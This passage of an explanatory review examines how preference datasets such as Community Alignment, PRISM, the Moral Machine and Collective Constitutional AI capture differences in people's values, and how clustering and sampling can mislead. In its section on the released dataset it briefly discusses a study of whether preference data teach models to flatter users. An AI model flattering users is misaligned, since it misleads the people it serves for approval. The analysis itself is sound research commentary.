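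If everybody picked at random among the three curated responses, with three choices per axis, 37 percent of people would score below 0.5 and 37 percent above it. The scores would still peak at "balanced", and about 14 percent of people would fall in each quadrant, even though everybody had the same preferences. Real participants probably had reasons for their choices, but measuring how much they differ would require checking whether a person's score on half of the prompts predicts their score on the other half.

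### What 21 models wrote

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and sampled 20 responses to each prompt. GPT-4o classified each response by which side of the balanced response shown to participants it fell on. On the curated responses, its judgments were correct 80 to 84 percent of the time for the traditional axis and 88 to 91 percent for the survival axis.

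In English, nearly all the models' average scores were in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. The models also leaned that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less uniformly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. These averages measure how consistently a model leans to one side, not how far it leans. A model whose every response was slightly more secular than the balanced one would score 1, the same as a person who always chose the most secular option.

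According to the paper, the models' English responses match only 41 percent of human preference scores. This is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two axes. If both of those lowest scores were 0.5, people choosing at random three times per axis would produce 40 percent, so the 41 percent is a poor estimate of how many people the models suit. On average across the five countries, participants chose the default response, a typical model answer, 49 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

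The paper's figures on coverage are better evidence about the limit on rank, because they concern only the responses. Developers usually produce candidate responses by temperature sampling, which means running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. On average across the 21 models, only 15 percent of sets of four such responses included a traditional response, and 30 percent included a survival response. In most sets, an annotator who wanted either kind had no way to show it. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four responses began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

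Sampling more responses is an inefficient solution. If the chance of a traditional response were the same for every prompt, 15 percent coverage would mean that about 4 percent of responses were traditional, and covering 60 percent of prompts would take about 23 responses to each. Coverage also didn't rise steadily with temperature, since more varied wording doesn't necessarily express more varied values.

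The researchers instead asked a model to write all four responses at once and to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose from 15 to 60 percent for traditional values and from 30 to 53 percent for survival values, although the instruction mentions neither axis. In the procrastination example, one of GPT-4o's new responses suggested spending five minutes on the task, while another said life isn't all about productivity.

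### Uniform wording and uniform ideas

Researchers disagree about how uniform model responses are in general. Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported that when they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the responses formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Jiang's team had shared responses from 43 models with them, and the river appeared in 90 percent of those and in 81 percent of the responses they collected from 15 other models. Weaving appeared in 3 percent of the shared responses.

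One dominant idea can restrict annotators' choices as much as two clusters can. When four responses are drawn at random from these pools, all four mention a river between 42 and 66 percent of the time. In those sets, an annotator's preference for another metaphor can't affect which response they choose.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline Jiang's team used for similarity, which was responses to unrelated prompts. Those have a median cosine similarity of only 0.11, while responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas have a median of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8, compared with at least 61 percent of the same-prompt pairs in the original study. So models do repeat themselves, but less than the original baseline suggested. We also don't know whether people would repeat themselves less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried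 to collect human answers to three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Their experiments with rewording show that the number of directions in an embedding is a poor guide to how much choice annotators have. When they told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the effective rank of the pooled responses rose from 44 to 120. But the effective number of distinct ideas, which a language model labelled, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could easily be chance. A dataset can therefore seem to give annotators a lot to disagree about even when its responses mostly express the same few ideas in different words.

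### Training on responses that barely differ

Community Alignment also tested whether uniform responses prevent training methods from learning a preference known to exist. It used PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of candidate responses: four from Llama-3.3-70B at temperature 1, PRISM's own responses from 21 models, and four that Llama wrote together under the diversity instruction. GPT-4o replaced the annotators and always chose the response that best expressed one type of value, such as traditional values. Ties for first place were broken arbitrarily.

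The researchers then trained two Llama models on these choices by several methods and had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50 percent means no change towards the value. The table gives the results for the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, after supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the chosen responses, and direct preference optimisation makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

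| Value that GPT-4o preferred | One model, temperature sampling | PRISM's original responses | One model, diverse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Diverse responses from one model worked much better than PRISM's responses from 21 models. If the candidates barely differ on an axis, many choices between them are nearly random, and the model has little to learn from. The same diverse sets moved the model towards traditional or secular values, depending on which responses GPT-4o chose, so the gain can't come merely from having more unusual text to imitate.

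With PRISM's responses, the highest win rate across all methods and both models was 65 percent, so the paper's statement that all methods fail with ordinary responses is too strong. Diverse responses also didn't always help. When the researchers put ten example choices in the smaller model's prompt instead of training it, the win rate for survival values was 43 percent with diverse responses and 49 percent with PRISM's.

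These experiments show that a lack of variation between responses can hide a preference even when it determines every choice. This fits with Eldagla and colleagues' result on PRISM, where they recovered a planted preference after adding a large difference between the responses. The experiments can't show how many dimensions real annotators' preferences have, because no people made the choices and each run involved only one preference.

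### The released dataset

The researchers used the diversity instruction to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among three diverse responses and one default response in the first turn of each conversation, and among four diverse responses in later turns. They also explained their choice for 44 percent of the comparisons.

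At least ten people judged the same set of responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so their disagreement can be seen directly, unlike in PRISM. This is the dataset's most useful feature for measuring rank.

The dataset still restricts what people can disagree about. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses, so they probably vary less in accuracy and general style than PRISM's, which came from models of very different ability. The researchers also told Llama to avoid politics, health, misinformation and human rights, among other subjects, when it generated the shared prompts. Annotators could raise political or religious questions in their own conversations, but those conversations overlap less between people than the shared prompts do.

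Responses that differ in values can be nearly identical in other respects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which examines whether preference data teach models to flatter users, graded how agreeable responses were in 3,144 English examples from Community Alignment. In 68 percent of the 9,432 resulting pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. The chosen response was more agreeable in 16.5 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7 percent. This nearly even split could mean that people don't care about agreeableness, or that as many people like it as dislike it. Pairs in which both responses are equally agreeable can't show which explanation is right.

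### Axes that researchers supply

Making responses differ on chosen axes creates the opposite problem, because those axes will tend to appear in the results. If tastes are unrelated and the responses' qualities vary independently, the amount of disagreement a quality produces is

(variance of people's weights on it) × (average squared difference between the responses on it)

Suppose the weight people give to humour has a variance of 9, and the weight they give to formality has a variance of 1. If the responses in each pair differ by one unit on both qualities, humour accounts for 90 percent of the disagreement. If a researcher instead writes pairs that differ by four units in formality and one in humour, formality accounts for 64 percent and becomes the main dimension, although people's tastes haven't changed.

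Directly estimating how much people's weights vary removes the effect of the study's design, but only once we have decided how much humour counts as one unit. There is no natural way to compare a unit of humour with a unit of formality. We could reasonably measure both against the range of responses that users would encounter, but the ranking of dimensions would then depend on which models they use.

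The survey of 15,000 people is an extreme case of this problem. Its about 42 prompts on the two map axes, with four responses each, could produce a table of rank up to 126, but the researchers reduced each person's choices to two averages, so the result has two dimensions by construction. The averages don't show whether someone who chooses the traditional response to one prompt tends to choose it on others, so "traditional values" may only describe the responses and not a lasting taste.

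The researchers chose the two map axes after an exploratory study with about 200 people in each country, who judged responses to ten prompts and wrote their own preferred responses to four more. The two axes stood out among four candidate dimensions taken from earlier research. But the participants had seen responses designed to illustrate those four dimensions, which may have influenced what they wrote. The researchers explicitly don't claim that the two axes describe all human preferences. They use the axes to show that ordinary sampling misses even some well-known differences in values, and this doesn't depend on how many dimensions preferences have.

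The general instruction to represent diverse values doesn't name an axis, but it still encourages the model to vary values rather than, say, accuracy or humour. It may also bring values into responses where they don't belong, which would explain the irrelevant advice about sustainability that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment.

An axis introduced in this way can even create new preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that people sometimes form preferences on the spot from whatever features stand out. If one of four responses about planning a holiday mentions prayer, an annotator may choose or reject it for that reason, even if they never wanted a chatbot to take a position on religion. A model fitted to such choices could include a religious dimension that disappears when the same annotator compares ordinary responses.

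## Whether annotators form groups by country, demographics or opinion

If annotators fall into a few distinct groups, a developer can train one reward model per group. But if they vary smoothly along a few dimensions, any border between groups is arbitrary because people just on either side of it are almost identical. A diagram in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) illustrates the first possibility. It shows users in separate clusters, with the average user in a sparsely populated region between them.

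But an average that fits nobody isn't evidence of clusters. Suppose people's weights follow a bell curve on each of several unrelated tastes. With two tastes, 39 percent of people are within one standard deviation of the average person. With ten, only about one in 6,000 is, even though people still don't form separate groups.

### Why clustering always finds groups

A common clustering algorithm, k-means, places k centres among the data points, assigns each person to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It always returns k groups, even if the data contain no distinct groups.

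K-means clustering can produce groups that look like strong evidence of distinct types of annotators even when there are none. Suppose annotators' weights on detail follow a single bell curve. With k = 2, the algorithm splits the curve at its average, and the two groups' averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart. These two groups account for 64 percent of the variance in the weights, and three groups would account for 81 percent. A fifth of the annotators are within a quarter of a standard deviation of the border between the two groups.

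To check for real groups, researchers can simulate people from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real data. They then cluster the simulated people in the same way and see whether the groups in the real data are more compact. In the example, two groups would have to account for clearly more than 64 percent of the variance. Higashi made a similar comparison using simulations of art raters, and smooth variation fitted the results better than a separate group with reversed tastes.

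Another check is to repeat the clustering on random subsets of people. If the groups change from one subset to the next, they are probably not real. This happens when the data points form a round cloud in two dimensions, because k-means can cut it at any angle. But stable groups may still be arbitrary, since k-means cuts a long, thin cloud across the middle every time.

The most useful test for reward models is to predict new people's choices. Researchers assign each new person to a group using half of that person's choices, then predict the other half. Adding the person's position within the group should improve the predictions if people vary smoothly, provided there are enough choices to estimate that position, but it adds nothing if people belong to types.

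### The Moral Machine's three clusters

The best-known clusters of moral preferences come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose which of two groups of characters a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two on each of six contrasts (humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, higher or lower status) and one at random. The dilemmas also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

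Each of the nine preferences is measured as a difference in the probability of sparing characters. For age the difference was 0.49, so when a young group faced an elderly one, visitors spared the young about 75 percent of the time and the elderly about 25 percent. The difference for staying on course was only 0.06.

Awad and colleagues computed the nine scores for each of 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and put them on a common scale. Their clustering method starts with each country in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add least to the variance within clusters when combined. This produces a tree, and the number of clusters depends on where the analyst cuts it. The tree has three large branches near the top.

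| Cluster | Countries | How its average preferences differ |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger preference for staying on course |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | Weaker preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some places with French influence | Stronger preferences for sparing women, the young, the fit and people of higher status, and a weaker one for humans over pets |

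To validate the method, Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine clusters instead of three and compared them with nine cultural regions from Inglehart and Welzel's map. They found that 59 percent of the countries belong to the most common region in their cluster, far more than in a typical random grouping. This shows that culturally similar countries give similar answers, but not that the clusters are separate, because dividing countries that vary continuously into nine neighboring groups would also beat random grouping. Some of the clusters also look odd. One contains only Kenya, and another puts Vietnam and Tunisia with the United States and Britain.

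The country scores also have no obvious low-dimensional structure. Most of the nine preferences are only weakly correlated across countries. The correlations that Awad and colleagues report imply that the two strongest dimensions account for only about 43 percent of the variance, compared with more than 70 percent for the ten items behind the map of world values. Sampling error probably explains part of the difference. If 100 respondents each judge two dilemmas about age, their country's score has a standard error of about 0.06, which is large because most countries score between about 0.4 and 0.6.

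Later work supports the idea that countries differ mainly in emphasis. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. They found the same qualitative pattern in every country, but its strength varied considerably.

The Moral Machine's website can make these differences look like differences in direction, because it rescales each preference so that the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses these rescaled scores. For sparing more people, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68, which means that Japan had the weakest preference of the ranked countries. On the original scale, even the lowest countries score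 roughly 0.4, so their respondents spared the larger group about 70 percent of the time.

### Differences between people in the same country

The 2018 study doesn't measure how much individuals differ within a country, but its scores suggest that country explains little of the variation in individual choices. If countries' age scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, country accounts for about 0.3 percent of the variance in individual choices between young and old. Much of the remaining variance may come from people choosing inconsistently rather than from lasting differences between them. Each session includes only two dilemmas about age, which is too few to distinguish these explanations.

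Demographics also had small effects. Among 492,921 visitors who completed a survey, Awad and colleagues estimated the effects of age, education, gender, income, politics and religion on each preference. All were below 0.1 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. Men's preference for sparing female characters, for example, was about 0.06 weaker than women's. When the researchers split respondents into two groups by each characteristic, both groups leaned the same way on all nine preferences.

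However, individuals may still lean different ways. If a quarter of the people in every demographic group always spared the elderly and the rest always spared the young, every group's average would favour the young.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) treats variation within countries explicitly. It assumes that person i in group g has weights

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

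where w_g is the group's average and Σ_g describes how its members differ. Large values on the diagonal of Σ_g mean that people disagree about how much a particular consideration matters. The other values show which tastes go together. If Σ_g is zero, everyone in a country is identical and a group model is enough. The paper fits the model to 99 Danish respondents and finds visible differences between them, though 13 choices per person can't determine anyone's weights precisely. The model also assumes a bell curve within the country, so it can't test whether Danes form clusters.

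### Opinion groups in Collective Constitutional AI

People can also be grouped by opinion instead of nationality. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a chatbot. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own.

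*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Polis found the opinion groups. The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each of the 275 statements that remained after moderation. Principal component analysis reduces each row to a position in two dimensions, and k-means then groups nearby participants. Polis uses two dimensions by default, which also makes it possible to show everyone on a flat map. The procedure would therefore return two dimensions even if opinions varied along ten.

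K-means produced two groups, with 708 and 386 members. These add up to 1,094, but the paper reports 1,002 participants. On average, participants voted on fewer than 40 of the 275 statements, so their positions are also uncertain.

The groups mostly agreed. Huang and colleagues measured this with group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with a statement. The average was 0.64 and the median 0.70, with a range from 0.04 to 0.96. With two groups, a score of 0.70 corresponds to about 84 percent agreement in each. Their polarisation index is 0 when all votes go the same way and 1 when agreement and disagreement are equally common. Its median was 0.25, the value for a statement with 87.5 percent agreement and 12.5 percent disagreement.

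The groups affected which principles went into the chatbot's constitution, because the researchers chose the statements with the highest group-aware consensus. Suppose 95 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one agree with one statement, while 75 percent of both groups agree with another. The first statement has more support overall, 79 percent compared with 75, but it ranks lower because its group-aware consensus is only 0.48, compared with 0.56 for the second.

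A large minority can keep a statement out if the clustering identifies it as a group, which partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process is a kind of majority rule. A minority that differs on a third dimension, or is too small to get its own cluster, cannot block statements this way.

High agreement on principles also doesn't mean that people have similar preferences between responses. Votes on one statement at a time show whether people value something, but show little about how much they value it relative to something else. In the worked example, Ada puts all her weight on detail and Cleo weighs detail and warmth equally. Both might agree that a chatbot should give detailed answers, but they would often choose differently when the more detailed answer was colder. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles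 to the model.

### Country and demographics in chatbot feedback

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues designed PRISM to link people's backgrounds to their judgments of chatbots. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), they first tested whether background predicts what people talk about. They regressed each of 22 topics on gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth, controlling for whether they had asked the participant to discuss something controversial or value-laden. About 11 percent of the coefficients were significant at the 1 percent level, so background has some influence. For example, older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones.

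Still, people from different backgrounds often asked similar things. In 84 percent of small clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues found that people disagreed about responses even when their prompts were the same, so differences in topic can't explain all the disagreement.

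Kirk and colleagues also ranked the 21 language models by participants' scores. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. But random samples of 100 participants also gave noisy rankings, with the top ten models close together, so a shift of several places in a small regional sample may be weak evidence of regional preferences. The data are from late 2023, and developers have since replaced most of those models, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest.

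In the American sample, the most popular model won only 45 percent of the time when participants chose among up to four responses. Kirk and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone, but this doesn't imply that there are groups with different favourites. The same person might prefer one model's answer about religion and another's about cooking.

PRISM's survey shows more directly how people's preferences are distributed. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that a chatbot reflect their values. The average was 54, with a standard deviation of 26, and the ratings nearly followed a bell curve. So people disagreed strongly, but they didn't divide into one camp that wanted this and another that didn't. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also reports survey scores on two value axes that had a single peak in every country.

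The PRISM figures above show whether background has an effect, but not what share of the disagreement it explains. For two equally large groups, that share is the square of half the gap between their averages, divided by the total variance. On PRISM's question about values, a gap of 13 points between two such groups would account for about 6 percent of the variance, and the other 94 percent would be within the groups.

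Measuring the share properly requires many people from each group to judge the same responses, preferably more than once. DICES, an earlier dataset of safety ratings, is closer to this design than PRISM. As Kirk and colleagues note, it records the demographics of several raters for each conversation, so researchers can compare members of a group with each other as well as with other groups. But if each person rates a conversation only once, some of the apparent variation within groups will come from individual raters being inconsistent. Demographics could therefore explain more of the variation in people's lasting preferences than in their individual ratings.

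### One reward model per group

A reward model for each country or demographic group can only capture differences between the groups' averages. If those differences account for 6 percent of the variance in people's tastes, the models miss the other 94 percent. In Community Alignment, knowing exactly how much weight each person gives to prose versus lists would add only one to two points of accuracy. With that 6 percent share, knowing only each person's group would add about a tenth of a point.

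Groups based on people's choices can capture more of the variation. If people differ in only one taste, two groups account for 64 percent of the variance even when people don't fall into distinct types, so a developer could reasonably use them as an approximation. Putting someone near the border in the wrong group does little harm, because both groups' models suit them about equally well.

The approximation gets worse quickly as the number of tastes grows. With five unrelated and equally important tastes, two groups account for only about 13 percent of the variance. Splitting people into high and low on every taste brings the share back to 64 percent but requires 32 groups. With 1,000 annotators, each group's reward model would have to learn from about 31 people. A model that uses a weighted sum of five components needs five numbers per person and learns the components from everyone's choices.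 Components are much more efficient than groups if people vary smoothly. If there really are a few types, groups need less data, because a new person's choices are needed only to identify their type.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a separate Bradley-Terry model with 24 weights to each of 137 countries in the Moral Machine data, then treats each country as a single voter. This is a sensible way to study agreement between countries, but each country's weights describe its residents' pooled choices, so residents who would consistently choose the opposite have no separate vote. The paper excludes countries whose model predicts less than half of the choices it was trained on. Guessing would get half right, so a model can pass this test and still describe the country's residents poorly.

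A group's average can still be a useful starting point for estimating an individual's preferences. Under the model fitted to the Danish respondents, the best estimate of a person's weight combines their own choices with their group's average, and relies more on the average when they have made few choices. Suppose weights on prose versus lists have a variance of 0.18 within a group, and a person's 15 comparisons give an estimate with an error variance of 0.3. The best estimate then draws about 38 percent from the person's own choices and 62 percent from the group's average.

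Groups that explain little of the variance can also matter for fairness. Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when different samples of participants choose one model for everybody. In the American data, samples of 100 white participants appeared to choose at least as well for the whole population as representative samples of the same size, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. A small average difference between groups can put the same people at a disadvantage every time, so developers have reason to check how a reward model performs for each group, even if they train only one model.
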